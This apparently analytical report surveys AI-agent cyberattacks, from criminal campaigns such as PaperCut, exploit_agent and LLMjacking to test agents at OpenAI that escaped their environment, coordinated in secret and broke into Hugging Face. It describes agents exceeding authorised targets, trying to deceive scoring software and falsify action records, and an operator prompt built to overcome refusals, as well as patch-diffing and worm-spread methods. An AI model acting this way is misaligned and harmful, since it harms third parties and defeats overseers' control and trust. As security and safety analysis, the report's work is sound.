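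Piazza told IT Brew that most of the AI attacks his team was seeing were not very successful. His remark covers only attacks the team could recognise as AI attacks, and newer cases have weakened it. Help Net Security's *Attackers breached 10 organizations with an open-source AI pentest framework* (2026) reports that in November Unit 42 described another group whose agents ran on GLM and DeepSeek models and gained access to systems or data at 10 of at least 19 organisations. Several of the later cases, including successful attacks, came to light because attackers had left servers open. *Inside Cairn* (Snorre, 2026) reports more than 20 exposed control panels for a single attack harness.

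## Attack systems found in use by criminals and spies

Other attackers relied on agents earlier or more successfully than the operator whose DeepSeek agent Unit 42 studied. Reports of those cases mix break-ins that investigators observed, conclusions they drew from an attacker's files, and functions that an attacker built but may never have used. Stolen data on an attacker's server, for example, is good evidence that someone broke in, but not that an agent did.

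### Claude Code against about 30 organisations

In September 2025 Anthropic detected a group using Claude Code to attack about 30 organisations. Anthropic believes the group works for the Chinese state. *Disrupting the first reported AI-orchestrated cyber espionage campaign* (Anthropic, 2025) describes how the group ran copies of the agent in teams, with some coordinating and others carrying out the attacks. Anthropic estimates that the agents did 80 to 90% of the tactical work on their own, at a rate no person could match. In an earlier case, from June 2025, people had directed the operation throughout.

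The percentage measures work rather than decisions. People chose the targets and approved the main steps, such as moving from reconnaissance to attack, using stolen credentials and selecting the data to take. Someone who approves five steps out of a thousand has done 0.5% of the work but may have made every important decision. Because of these approvals, the campaign does not reach level A4 on the scale that Lbath and colleagues use.

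Claude also sometimes reported credentials that did not work or presented public information as an important discovery, so the operators had to check its results. Only a handful of the attacks succeeded.

The attackers' requests went through Anthropic's own service, so the company could observe the automation directly, but outsiders could not. Some security researchers criticised the company's report because it named no victims and left out technical traces, such as network addresses, that other defenders could have looked for in their own records. CYFIRMA's *The Large-Scale AI-Powered Cyberattack* argues that the campaign sped up established methods of espionage without reinventing them. That seems right, though the campaign was not harmless, since established methods still work on many networks.

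### PaperCut: from patch to break-in in four hours

By spring 2026 criminals were using agents in a similar way. Help Net Security's *Threat actors are giving AI agents a bigger role in cyberattacks* (2026) describes an intruder, probably motivated by money, who took over an organisation's cloud systems and used them to plan, build and run a mass theft of credentials in under six hours. Agents managed the scanning, fixed errors, changed the addresses the attack came from and collected thousands of credentials from other organisations. Mandiant, Google's incident-response business, investigated the intrusion.

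The best-documented case involves PaperCut, software that organisations use to manage and charge for printing. On August 27 its maker warned customers about attacks on PaperCut servers, which turned out to exploit two zero-days, according to Help Net Security's *Attackers plant remote access tools on compromised PaperCut servers*. Together, the flaws let an outsider run commands without logging in. Four days later, an attacker who probably speaks Russian began a much larger campaign against servers whose owners had not updated to the patched version.

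GreyNoise, a company that monitors attacks across the internet, reconstructed the timeline. The attacker used hundreds of agents, which ran on a DeepSeek model in OpenAI's Codex harness.

| Time since the work began | Event |
|---|---|
| 0 | Downloaded the advisory and the software from before and after the patch |
| 1 hour 10 minutes | Compared the versions and developed exploits |
| 1 hour 50 minutes | Built a private test network with a vulnerable server |
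| 3 hours 55 minutes | Broke into a first real target, in Australia |
| 6 hours 15 minutes | Gained full control of that target's Windows domain |
| 17 hours 45 minutes | Launched the main campaign |

The attacker compromised 11 organisations in the first 26 seconds of the main campaign. By the end of September 2, the attacker had entered at least 440 PaperCut servers. These belonged to 395 identified organisations in 48 countries and to some that GreyNoise could not identify. Nearly half of the servers were in education, probably because schools and universities often use PaperCut.

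| Result | Cases | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Server compromised | 440 | 100% |
| Credentials collected | 280 | 64% |
| Secrets of the operating system or domain taken | 147 | 33% |
| Full control of the domain | 12 | 3% |

The last row probably understates what the agents could have done, because the attacker did not immediately follow up every break-in. In the 12 networks where the attacker took over the domain, the takeover took between 5 and 144 minutes. Ordinary defences stopped some attacks. Cloudflare's web application firewall, which filters hostile requests, kept the attacker out in one case.

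*Death by a Thousand PaperCuts*, by another security company, Blackpoint Cyber, explains what the agents contributed. Blackpoint found a publicly accessible folder on the attacker's server containing progress notes written from the point of view of an assistant working for a user. The notes recorded finished work, problems and next steps, so a later session could continue where the last one had stopped. When the user interrupted a slow scan, for example, the notes listed changes that would make the next one faster, starting with a quick check of whether a machine ran PaperCut.

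The attacker's software could process 200 targets at once and retry failures for up to 100 rounds. One file listed 291 failed targets by cause. At 161 of them, the attack seemed to run but never returned the expected output. Another 56 rejected a change of settings, 12 timed out and 2 failed for other reasons. At the remaining 60, the attacker's commands ran but could not create an administrator account, so these were break-ins even though the attacker counted them as failures. Sorting the failures by cause let the next round address each cause separately, whereas a simple script would have repeated the same attempt.

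People still took part in the campaign. Early on, the agent stopped to ask for permission to continue. GreyNoise told SC Media that the "overwhelming majority" of the tasks were autonomous, with a handful of apparent human interruptions. The attacker listed 28 countries to avoid, starting with Russia and China, but 20 of the 440 compromised servers were in countries on the list. GreyNoise does not know why the agents did not follow it. Other agents have also entered systems that nobody told them to attack.

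Google later reported only that this campaign likely used AI, according to TechRadar's *Google claims it has seen the first fully autonomous cyberattack*. GreyNoise and Blackpoint are more certain, and the progress notes justify their confidence. The notes are also evidence that a DeepSeek model can do much more than it did in Unit 42's case, where it didn't break into anything. This time the flaw could be exploited without logging in, and the agents could practise on a vulnerable server before attacking real ones.

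Almost all of the four days between the advisory and the campaign passed before the attacker started, so the agents' work took only a small part of that time. An attacker who repeated this work on the day a patch was released would be ready by that evening, before many organisations had installed the update.

### An agent that runs on stolen models

Help Net Security's *Hackers hijack exposed AI models to launch cyberattacks at victims’ expense* (2026) describes an agent that its operators planned to run on other people's models. In summer 2026 the security company Symantec set up a honeypot, a decoy that looked like an unprotected AI service. The operators mistook it for a real model and sent it their full instructions and definitions of about 74 tools.

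The instructions authorised the agent to work for up to 100,000 steps without asking a person. It was to scan the internet for targets, exploit common web software, steal databases and credentials, and install programs that mine cryptocurrency for the operators. Part of the text was meant to overcome commercial models' refusals. The stolen model would only plan the attack and choose the tools, while the operators' software did the scanning and exploitation. The model's owner might therefore see only text requests and a larger bill.

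Symantec's decoy recorded the instructions but did not run any of the tools. The 100,000 steps are therefore a limit the operators set, and the number of steps the agent took is unknown. A day later the decoy received a script for installing a mining program, apparently written for servers that handle video from security cameras, and did not run that either. The case is strong evidence of what the operators intended, but only weak evidence that their agent worked. TechRadar's *Rogue AI agent engages 'Skynet mode' to search the internet* says the criminals managed to steal login credentials, but also notes that Symantec does not say how many victims the agent compromised, if any. The decoy logged more than 127,000 requests. Most came from people or programs looking for open models or trying stolen keys, so the total doesn't measure this agent's activity.

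### What LLMjacking costs, and who pays

LLMjacking means running a language model at someone else's expense, through a stolen key or an exposed server. The victim loses processing time if the model runs on their own hardware, or pays for each token if it belongs to a company such as OpenAI. The attacker also stays anonymous and avoids having their own account banned.

For someone running a single agent, the last two benefits may matter more than the money saved. A run of 100,000 steps at 10,000 tokens each would use a billion tokens. At the rates AISI reported in July, that would cost about $850 with Claude Opus 4.6 and about $12 with DeepSeek V4-Pro. An attacker satisfied with a cheap open-weight model would therefore save very little by stealing access to it.

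Criminals who resell access save much more. Techzine's *First large-scale LLMjacking generates tens of thousands of attacks* describes an operation in the winter of 2025–26. One group of machines searched for exposed AI services, another tested them, and a marketplace sold access to models from more than 30 providers at 40 to 60% below the normal price. Decoys recorded 35,000 attack sessions, or about 972 a day. Attackers began trying to use an exposed service within hours after it appeared in public scan results.

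Mandiant responded to several LLMjacking cases in 2026, according to Help Net Security's *Google finds AI agent writing and launching exploits with no human* (2026). Fraudulent charges sometimes passed $100,000 in a day and reached $1 million in the worst cases before anyone stopped them. In one case, a network of hijacked machines used leaked credentials to make millions of requests in about 24 hours.

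Infobae's *Ciberdelincuentes crearon un agente de IA que secuestra servidores para atacar* (2026) reports that SentinelLabs and Censys found 175,000 publicly reachable installations of Ollama, a program for running open-weight models on one's own computer, in 130 countries. Ollama doesn't require a password by default. Many of these machines probably run models too small to plan a difficult attack, so the total overstates what an attacker could gain.

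An intruder could also use a victim's cloud account to run a separate model. Help Net Security reports that in the cases Mandiant handled, attackers broke into cloud systems and used up the victims' computing power and model quotas. Air and colleagues thought the main obstacle to self-replication outside the laboratory would be finding a vulnerable server with a suitable graphics card. An attacker who controls a company's cloud account may be able to rent the hardware instead, which would make cloud credentials more valuable to them than access to most individual servers.

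### Ready-made attack harnesses

Criminals don't have to build their own harness either. Infobae also reports that the security company Zenity Labs observed three operators using exposed model servers between March and May. One loaded a public attack harness called Strix with a 140,000-character message and directed it at a working French auction site. Another loaded HexStrike AI, which gives a model about 150 security tools.

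Google has since seen attackers use or test several such harnesses, most of them made for authorised penetration tests. The evidence that they were used in real attacks varies by harness.

| Harness | What investigators reported |
|---|---|
| ARTEX | Use against organisations in finance, government, healthcare and other sectors since at least August 2026 |
| CAIRN | Intrusion activity against targets that included the US aerospace sector |
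| PentAGI, customised | Reconnaissance and scanning of organisations across Asia |
| CyberStrikeAI, HexStrike AI | Experiments by attackers |
| A Chinese-linked group's own harness | Signs of development, probably for espionage |

The FBI issued a warning about ARTEX on November 13. Infosecurity Magazine's *Fully Autonomous Agentic Attacks Are Three Months Away, Google Warns* adds that South Korean financial institutions were among the victims. By contrast, the reported PentAGI activity stopped at scanning, so the use of a capable harness doesn't show that an attacker got past the first stage.

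These tools find and exploit simple flaws, and they lower the skill an attacker needs. Hindustan Times' *Threat actors using AI to mount cyberattacks, often without human help* quotes John Hultquist, chief analyst at Google Threat Intelligence Group, who says attackers still mostly go after known, unfixed problems, but much faster and on a larger scale.

### exploit_agent

In September 2026 Google said that it had not yet seen attackers use a fully autonomous system against real targets. On November 16 it reported that its researchers had found a system that came closer, called exploit_agent, on an exposed server. The system had several agents and used both commercial models and models the operator could run locally. It monitored popular web applications for security updates, worked out what each update had fixed, wrote an exploit for the flaw and ran it, without needing human approval for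 any step.

The method works because a patch has to change the faulty code. Suppose a web application lets visitors change a setting that only administrators should control. The patch adds a check on whether the visitor is an administrator. Anyone who compares the two versions can see the new check and infer that sites still running the old version lack it. A real update may change hundreds of files for reasons unrelated to security, so the hard part is recognising which change fixes the flaw. People have compared patches this way for years, but it takes skill and patience, and a model can do it for one update after another.

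Google thinks models are particularly good at finding n-days, flaws that the software's maker has already fixed, according to NTN24's *Google lanza preocupante advertencia sobre la IA en manos de ciberdelincuentes*. The models can concentrate on the code before and after the fix, the release notes and any published research. Finding a zero-day means searching much more code with no hint that a flaw exists. Google says exploit_agent automated the "discovery" of vulnerabilities, but the process it describes finds n-days, and a site that installs the update promptly is safe from them.

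The server held data stolen from victims, which is good evidence of real break-ins. It also held scripts for use after a break-in, which explored the victim's internal network, guessed passwords, or installed web shells (small programs that let an intruder control a web server from outside). Another script removed web shells left by other attackers, so the operator evidently expected to find servers that others had already hacked. Google concluded from data about the victims that the operator was interested in French websites in media, entertainment and education.

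NDTV's *Google Warns 'Era Of Autonomous AI Attacks Has Arrived'* points out that Google gives no number of victims and does not establish that an exploit written by exploit_agent led to any of the thefts. The operator could have entered some sites by guessing passwords. A note in the configuration file calls the system a "pilot", which suggests an early trial. The file's comments were in Russian, but Cybersecurity360's *Google scopre exploit_agent* cautions that this is not reliable evidence of where the operator comes from. The same article reports that the system had examined the access controls of Spectra, an add-on for WordPress websites, but this doesn't show that it broke into any site that uses Spectra.

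exploit_agent is designed to be more independent than the PaperCut agents. It watches for updates continuously, whereas someone apparently chose PaperCut as the target. Its known results are much weaker. GreyNoise counted hundreds of servers compromised in the PaperCut attacks and timed the first break-ins to the second, while Google has published nothing comparable about exploit_agent.

Press accounts disagree about how much Google claimed. Rediff's *Google Detects First AI-Led Autonomous Cyberattack* (2026) describes the case as the first observed attack in which an AI system found and exploited flaws without human intervention. Infosecurity Magazine, writing about the same report, says Google expects sophisticated, fully autonomous attacks in the next three to six months. The two accounts are consistent if Google means that attackers have automated finding and exploiting a flaw, but not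 yet a whole intrusion, from choosing a victim to stealing its data. Google's *The era of autonomous attacks has arrived* is less precise than either account and then immediately promotes the company's defensive products.

### Speed at the expense of stealth

Google says the attack systems now in use "trade stealth for velocity". They send a lot of traffic, use names that defenders can recognise, and leave traces in the code they produce. A careful human intruder would work more slowly and try to look like an ordinary user.

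How much this helps defenders depends partly on how long the attack takes. In the PaperCut campaign, the agents began collecting credentials within a minute of launch, so an alarm read the next morning comes too late to prevent that. Noise also does little harm to an attacker who will accept any victim, because hundreds of targets remain even if a few defenders respond in time.

Spies usually want one particular organisation and may want to stay inside it for months. Invented details and noisy tools make such an operation less reliable, so Google expects stealthy espionage groups to use these systems selectively, according to TechRadar's account of the November report. Google also expects the systems to become stealthier, but Irregular's test of GPT-6 Astra gives reason to doubt that stealth will improve as fast as attacking ability. The model was much better than its predecessor at exploitation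 but hardly better at evasion.

### The race between patch and attack

In September Google published figures on how often attackers exploit newly disclosed flaws. Help Net Security's *The vulnerabilities AI finds are the ones attackers want* (2026) gives the totals and the monthly averages for zero-days. The other figures can be calculated from these.

| | 2025 | January to August 2026 |
|---|---|---|
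| Flaws exploited, total | 127 | 141 |
| Flaws exploited, per month | 10.6 | 17.6 |
| Zero-days, per month | 8 | 11 |
| N-days, per month | About 3 | About 7 |

Exploitation of n-days more than doubled, while exploitation of zero-days rose by about three a month. Google suggests attackers may be using models to analyse patches and quickly turn them into exploits. That is plausible, but the figures can't confirm it because they don't record how the exploits were made. Attackers also had more flaws to choose from, since monthly disclosures rose from 5,045 in January to 10,740 in August. They exploited only about one in 431 of the flaws disclosed in 2026.

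Google counted 22 exploited zero-days in August. An average of 11 a month over eight months means about 88 in total, so the other seven months averaged between nine and ten, only slightly more than in 2025. August's count does not establish a trend, and ITPro's *Vulnerability disclosures are rocketing, but AI is changing the types of flaw* (2026) quotes Google's warning that a single campaign or a busy month for patches can easily affect such small counts.

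There is some evidence that criminals use models to find zero-days too. In May, Google reported an exploit for a previously unknown flaw in a web-based administration tool. The exploit let an attacker get around the second step of a login. SiliconANGLE (2026) reports that Google was highly confident that a model had helped find the flaw and write the exploit, partly because the code included an invented severity score. The criminals planned to use the exploit on many targets, but their mistakes probably interfered. Google told the tool's maker, which fixed the flaw.

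Attackers could already exploit some flaws within hours of disclosure. In the PaperCut case, the agents' speed mattered less than the labour they saved in attacking hundreds of different servers and dealing with each kind of failure. If attacks come to require little labour, attackers can exploit flaws that would once have brought in too little to be worth the trouble.

Models also produce many exploits that don't work. On October 21 the developers of PHP, a programming language that much of the web runs on, released patches for two flaws. Hundreds of supposed exploits, probably written with language models, then appeared online, and none worked. Defenders had to check them while looking for signs of real attacks. The fakes may waste attackers' time as well. The agent in Unit 42's case chose its exploit partly because it was popular on GitHub, and an agent that does the same after the next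 major patch may download one that never worked.

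## Test agents that broke into real companies

In July 2026, agents that OpenAI was testing broke into Hugging Face, a company that runs a model-sharing site, without being told to. OpenAI was measuring how well its models could exploit software flaws, and the agents left the test environment, reached the internet and attacked Hugging Face to get help with the test. Anthropic, Meta and Google have since confirmed that their own models entered real systems during tests. OpenAI had transcripts of its agents' actions and written reasoning, so outside researchers could examine how and why they attacked.

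### The intrusion as Hugging Face saw it

Hugging Face's *Security incident disclosure* (2026), published on July 16, described an attack that an autonomous agent system ran from start to finish. The company did not yet know which model the system used.

Hugging Face's servers automatically process the datasets that people upload to its site. The agents uploaded malicious datasets that exploited two weaknesses in this processing. One let them read private files on a server, including credentials. The other, a template injection flaw, let them run commands. They then gained full control of a machine, collected more credentials and moved into several internal clusters (groups of machines managed together).

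noze's *Hugging Face publishes the technical timeline of the intrusion*, a summary of the longer report that Hugging Face released on July 27, gives the number of actions for each day.

| Date | Actions | Main activity |
|---|---|---|
| July 9 | 3,779 | Reaching the internet and setting up a base |
| July 10 | 1,135 | Reconnaissance |
| July 11 | 7,677 | Break-in, privilege escalation, lateral movement |
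| July 12 | 3,892 | Exploring the internal network and source code |
| July 13 | 1,130 | Copying data out and cleaning up |

The agents first ran commands at about 16:00 UTC on July 11. They had full control of a machine within four hours and administrator-level access to a cluster by about midnight. According to OpenAI's technical report of August 26, they took less than 13 hours to get from one compromised program to administrative access in several clusters.

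Ordinary mistakes made this easier. According to noze, a setup error had given one shared account full rights over several clusters. The agents also found a key for creating valid identity tokens and another for joining the company's private network, so they could log in to many of their targets without exploiting new flaws.

The only customer content the agents accessed was five datasets, which appeared to hold challenges and solutions from ExploitGym, the test they were taking, and CyberGym, a similar test. They also read records of searches on the dataset server. Hugging Face found no tampering with public models or datasets. OpenAI later reported that the agents downloaded four private code repositories and took credentials for cloud accounts and Hugging Face's messaging system. It said they also modified a private repository and proposed a change to its code, which never went into use.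 But noze says Hugging Face's review found no unauthorised changes. OpenAI's account is probably more complete on this point, because OpenAI could draw on the agents' own records.

The agents carelessly left stolen files in public repositories, where anyone might have found them. *Dead drops in public*, a sponsored article in SC Media, reports that an outside security team retrieved 510 files from two of these repositories, including largely intact stolen files.

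### How the two companies noticed

Hugging Face uses a language model to sort its security alerts, and a combination of alerts revealed the break-in. But according to noze's summary, several systems had raised alerts during the attack, and nobody gave them a high enough priority or connected them in time. July 11 was a Saturday, and the security team cut off the agents' access on Monday. Hugging Face has since changed its alerts so that a serious one reaches a person within minutes on any day of the week.

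OpenAI took longer. On July 5 its staff found that agents taking the same test had seized control of an internal service. After repairs, the company resumed its cyber tests on July 7. In its first statement, on July 21, OpenAI (2026) said its security team had discovered the activity internally. The August report shows this was only partly true. An alert on July 19 concerned separate activity inside OpenAI, and the company connected its agents to the Hugging Face break-in on July 20, four days after Hugging Face announced it.

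### What the published figures count

Press accounts usually say the agents took about 17,600 actions between July 9 and 13. The count and dates match Hugging Face's reconstruction. *More on the OpenAI Agent’s Attack on Hugging Face* (Schneier on Security, 2026) reproduces the summary of that reconstruction. The total includes two days of preparation before the agents first got into Hugging Face's production systems early on July 11. They lost access about two and a half days later. *Hugging Face drops in-depth hack report, while OpenAI gives us 7 bullets* (Forlini, 2026) notes that most of the actions failed.

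noze says the agents kept programs running on 11 of Hugging Face's machines, while OpenAI says they ran commands on 41 "workers". Both counts may be right, because workers are programs that process datasets and several can run on one machine. Neither count is the number of machines the agents fully controlled, which OpenAI gives only as "at least one" in production. noze also says the agents could reach 181 devices through the private network, which doesn't mean they broke into them.

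A customer of Modal, a cloud company, was running an unprotected program there, which the agents took over and used as their base. Modal's own platform was not compromised, though some early reports said the agents had also hacked Modal. OpenAI says the agents used four accounts on four outside services during the incident.

### Investigating with an open-weight model

Hugging Face first tried commercial language models to help it read more than 17,000 recorded events. This required submitting large amounts of real attack code, and the providers' safeguards blocked the requests because they could not distinguish an investigator from an attacker. Forlini identifies the models as Anthropic's Opus and Fable.

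The company therefore ran the open-weight model GLM-5.2 on its own servers. The agents had scrambled much of their traffic, and a simple search of the logs found only a quarter of the secrets they had taken. GLM-5.2 helped decode the rest. Hugging Face says the analysis took hours instead of days. Running the model in-house also kept the stolen credentials in the logs from leaving the company.

Hugging Face advises others to choose and test such a model before they need it, and says this is not an argument against safeguards on commercial models. Alternatively, providers could approve defenders in advance. OpenAI gave Hugging Face this kind of access, but only after the attack. Advance approval may suit many smaller companies better, because they lack the hardware and staff that Hugging Face has to run a large model at short notice.

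Two outside investigators from METR and one from Redwood Research spent six days at OpenAI studying about 1,300 transcripts, and published their findings in *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, 2026). OpenAI's cyber safeguards interfered with their analysis too, until the company gave them a version of GPT-5.6 Sol without those safeguards.

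Relying on models to analyse the transcripts is also risky. The agents doing this work overlooked a large amount of data when preparing one chart, invented differences between two sets of transcripts, and tended to adopt the point of view of the agent they were studying. Hugging Face's reconstruction depended on similar help, so its detailed counts may contain errors, although OpenAI's records confirm the main events.

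### Seven hundred attackers

Hundreds of agents took part in the attack, although Hugging Face's reconstruction refers to "the agent". OpenAI had started tens of thousands of agents on ExploitGym and meant to keep them isolated from one another. Wijk and colleagues found that about 1,200 of them discovered a way to exchange messages and about 700 of these joined the attack. Roughly 95% ran on an internal research model that OpenAI had trained to be persistent and to work with other agents. The rest ran on GPT-5.6 Sol. OpenAI had turned off the cyber safeguards it applies to public models to measure the most the models could do.

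Many of the agents were working on tasks that may have been impossible. ExploitGym has 898 tasks, including 198 that no model has ever solved, and those 198 made up 93% of the tasks discussed in the messages. Within hours the agents had worked out how to produce the correct answers without doing the hacking. They believed the scoring software would check how they got their answers and reject any produced this way, so they looked for a way to deceive it. Some also experimented with falsifying the records of their actions. But OpenAI was not checking how the agents got their answers, so they could have passed by submitting the ones they had.

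Wijk and colleagues had a model classify the motives of 100 agents that joined the attack during its busiest hour. The model judged that about 60% mainly wanted to learn how the scoring worked, while about 30% mainly wanted the test's solutions or records of other agents' attempts. This differs from the explanation Hugging Face and OpenAI both gave at first, that the agents wanted to steal the solutions. However, the researchers did not check the model's labels carefully, and the two motives overlap.

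Far fewer agents were running by the time Hugging Face shut them out than at the attack's peak. At about 01:30 on July 12, a large share of the agents stopped at once, including all eleven that the researchers identified as the main coordinators. Something outside the agents' control probably ended their runs. The uploads described by SC Media ended at 01:38 the same night. The remaining agents kept working for another day and a half.

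### Incidents at Anthropic, Meta and Google

Between July 30 and September 9, Anthropic disclosed four incidents in which Claude models broke into real outside systems during cybersecurity tests. Anthropic had told the models they were in a simulation, but a misconfiguration had connected the tests to the internet. Claude Mythos 5 uploaded a malicious package to a public software repository, where people outside the test could have downloaded it.

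In *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (September 2026), Anthropic judged this behaviour misaligned. It concluded that the models had discounted evidence that their surroundings were real and had pursued their tasks recklessly. It found no attempt at concealment in the four cases.

Claude was supposed to attack in these tests, and its instructions, unlike OpenAI's, wrongly said that the targets were simulated. A careful human tester given the same assurance might also have begun the attack, but would be expected to stop and ask on seeing signs that a target belonged to a stranger.

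CNN reported in August that a Meta model had hacked another company during testing, and The Indian Express reported in September that Google's Gemini had hacked three. Meta and Google both confirmed that their models had entered real companies' systems. Four developers have had such cases, so a quirk of one model or one test is unlikely to explain them all. The number of cases is weak evidence of the models' skill, though, because "hacking a company" can mean anything from guessing a password to taking over its network.

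### Recklessness or obedience

Anthropic and OpenAI both describe the behaviour as misaligned. OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) says the models' actions were misaligned with the goals of their assigned tasks. On this view, the models tend to pursue tasks recklessly and treat limits as obstacles. Cal Newport, a computer scientist and writer, instead interprets the behaviour as the systems doing what people had built and told them to do.

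Much of the evidence fits Newport's reading. The developers told their models to hack, and OpenAI also removed the usual safeguards. OpenAI had trained its research model to be persistent, then gave it tasks that may have had no solution and enough computing power to keep trying for days. When OpenAI later repeated the test with the harness and instructions from its public products, attacks on outside infrastructure could fall by a factor of more than 100, which suggests that the behaviour depended heavily on the set-up. The reading also fits Anthropic's incidents well, since the models had been told to attack and had been told that the targets were not real.

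This explanation works less well for the attack on Hugging Face, because the agents' instructions limited them to one specified flaw in one target. Forlini's article, published four weeks before the outside investigators' report, suggested that the models may not have seen their actions as cheating. Wijk and colleagues found that agents often acknowledged they were going beyond the task. One wrote, "The user only authorizes target server, not HF infra." In the samples they examined, the researchers found no agent that decided the attack was an intended part of the test. Even so, of the 533 agents that were already exchanging messages when the attack began, more than 90% joined it.

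Requests from other agents may have seemed like instructions, and OpenAI had trained its models to collaborate. But only 25 of the 100 agents in the sample gave an assignment from another agent as a reason for joining. At least one agent recognised the activity as malicious and refused to take part.

A reckless disposition explains why agents would knowingly exceed their instructions, and signs of it appear outside this incident. OpenAI reviewed the research model's training and found that the model had increasingly probed systems outside its tasks, partly because this sometimes earned a reward. *OpenAI Models Hack Hugging Face* reports that AISI caught all five leading models it tested trying to cheat on its cyber tests, in 8 to 14% of runs. In about half of GPT-5.6 Sol's cheating runs, the model attacked a system other than its target. The agent that Buck Shlegeris left running on a home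 network in 2024 also went far beyond its instructions, though it was under much less pressure to succeed.

The agents were more cautious about destroying things or deceiving people than about entering systems without permission. Adrien Carreira, who helped write Hugging Face's report, told Forlini that whenever the agents sent the cloud service a potentially destructive request, they asked it only to simulate the result. One agent found email credentials and proposed writing to a dataset's owner to ask for access. It raised the concern that this would be manipulative and asked the other agents for approval, and ethical objections stopped the plan.

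Newport's reading is partly right about what the models were built to do, because training had rewarded similar behaviour, even though nobody at OpenAI intended it. OpenAI's agents disobeyed their written instructions, however, so the reading is wrong about what they were told to do. Correcting the instructions and set-up would be enough to prevent this behaviour if they were the whole problem. But if training has produced a general tendency, the same behaviour could appear in other tasks, and developers also need to change how they train their models.

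The company is still responsible under either reading. The security expert Bruce Schneier asked on his blog why the authorities had not charged OpenAI under the US computer crime law. He compared the case to the Morris worm, another experiment that got out of control.

### Capability against production systems

The Hugging Face case shows that the agents could break deep into a working company's systems. They chose the target themselves, nobody had planted the weaknesses, and the company had monitoring and a security team. The agents gained a foothold, escalated their privileges, moved between clusters and copied data out. By contrast, the DeepSeek agent that Unit 42 studied never gained a foothold, and AISI's simulated networks had nobody responding to alarms.

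OpenAI calls the systems the agents attacked "hardened", but that overstates their security, given the shared account with excessive rights and the keys left accessible. SANS Internet Storm Center's *When the "Autonomous Attacker" Is Your Own AI Model* argues that the attacker's speed and autonomy were new but its methods were familiar. That is a fair description of the lateral movement, but it understates how new the earlier stages were, in which the agents found and exploited previously unknown flaws.

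The scale of the effort makes the result hard to compare with a criminal's attack. Most transcripts were extremely long, often many millions of tokens, and Wijk and colleagues used an estimated $400,000 worth of model time just to analyse them. Few criminals could afford to run so many agents on so strong a model. However, much of the agents' work went into deceiving the scoring software, which an attacker interested only in Hugging Face would not have needed to do.

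GPT-5.6 Sol, the public model, did less than the research model. One Sol agent reproduced an exploit that another agent had found and ran commands on a Hugging Face server, but the server denied its attempts to go further. This result is consistent with AISI's later finding that GPT-5.6 Sol could not solve Zero Energy.

The agents also never moved their own models to Hugging Face's machines. The programs they left there relayed commands and results, while the models kept running on OpenAI's servers. If OpenAI had known about the attack, it could therefore have ended it at any time by stopping the test.

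## How far the evidence supports fears of self-spreading intrusion

An agent that installed its model on every machine it entered could not be shut down from one place, unlike OpenAI's agents at Hugging Face. People who fear this often have different threats in mind, and the evidence is much stronger for some than for others.

In automated crime, a person uses agents to attack more targets than they could handle alone. A released worm is an agent that a person orders to copy itself and then leaves to spread. In rogue replication, an agent starts copying itself when nobody asked it to.

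| Threat | What it requires | Closest case so far |
|---|---|---|
| Automated crime | A model, a harness and a person to start them | The PaperCut campaign, with at least 440 servers compromised |
| Released worm | An agent that finds new targets and installs a working copy on enough of them | The 33-machine test network, with planted weaknesses |
| Rogue replication | All that a worm needs, plus weights the agent can copy and a tendency to spread without orders | Copying in staged tests |

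Automated crime doesn't need self-replication, since an attacker can run hundreds of agents from rented machines and rent more if a provider shuts them down. A worm would also give the attacker free computing power, access to machines that aren't exposed to the internet, and copies that survive the loss of the first server. Air and colleagues think criminals and state-aligned groups both have reasons to want self-replication, such as keeping access to a network while its owner tries to force them out.

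An ordinary thief has little reason to use a self-spreading attack. A graphics card that can run Qwen3.6-27B rents for $1 to $2 an hour, so stealing the use of one saves little, and the thief loses control over where the attack spreads. These drawbacks matter less to someone who wants to cause damage. According to *AI Agents Enable Adaptive Computer Worms*, NotPetya, a worm released in 2017, did more than $10 billion of damage without a language model.

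### When a worm keeps spreading

Epidemiologists describe the spread of a disease by its reproduction number, R, the average number of new infections that each infection causes. A simple version for a worm multiplies four factors:

R = machines a copy tries before someone removes it × share of them that are reachable and vulnerable × chance of breaking into a vulnerable machine × chance of then installing a working copy

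A worm needs an R above 1 to keep spreading. If R is 2, each generation of copies is twice as large as the last, and the tenth generation after the first machine has 1,024 copies. If R is 0.5, each generation is half as large as the last, and an outbreak from one machine reaches an average of 1/(1 − 0.5) = 2 machines, including the first. Even with an R above 1, a worm can die out early by chance. If R is 1.2 and new infections occur independently, about 69% of outbreaks that start from a single machine will die out, although an attacker can make this less likely by starting from many machines.

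The two illustrations below use the rates for Qwen3.6-27B in Palisade's experiment and assume that a copy tries ten machines before someone removes it.

| Factor | Laboratory rates | Few vulnerable machines |
|---|---|---|
| Machines tried | 10 | 10 |
| Reachable and vulnerable | 100% | 0.1% |
| Break-in succeeds | 58% | 58% |
| Installation succeeds | 57% | 57% |
| R | 3.3 | 0.0033 |

The worm would spread quickly under laboratory conditions, where every target was vulnerable. If only one machine in a thousand were vulnerable, a copy would have to try about 3,000 machines to produce one new copy.

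At 54 minutes each, the average time per machine in Palisade's chain, full attacks on 3,000 machines would take almost four months. But if a scan can recognise the weakness, the copy can rule out most of those machines in seconds and find about three worth a long attack. In that case, a low share of vulnerable machines protects a network less than the four-month figure suggests. Scans usually can't recognise a reused password or a fault in a company's own web application.

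The formula also treats the factors as constant. A real worm takes the easy machines first, so R falls as it spreads.

### What a run of failures can rule out

Nobody has measured R for a language-model worm on the internet, but failed attacks can set limits on some of its components. If each attempt succeeds independently with probability p, the chance of n failures in a row is (1 − p)^n. The 95% upper limit on p is the value at which this chance falls to 5%. Because the natural logarithm of 0.05 is about −3, the limit is close to 3/n for all but small values of n.

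The agent in Unit 42's case scanned 84 Langflow installations and compromised none, which gives a 95% upper confidence limit of about 3/84, or 3.6%, on its success rate per installation. It also checked roughly 90 n8n installations without success, for a limit of about 3.3%. These rates depend on both the share of installations that are vulnerable and the agent's chance of breaking into a vulnerable one. They are very weak evidence about the agent's skill, because only four of the installations appeared to run a vulnerable version. Failing on all four is compatible with a success rate as high as 53% against vulnerable installations.

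The limits are also loose. FOFA listed 25,209 n8n installations in China, and 3.3% of them is about 830. If the true rate were that high and installation succeeded 57% of the time, a copy would need to check only about 53 machines to reach an R of one. So the failures don't rule out a worm that spreads, even if the tries were independent. They probably weren't, since installations of the same program share default settings and tend to resist an attack for the same reason.

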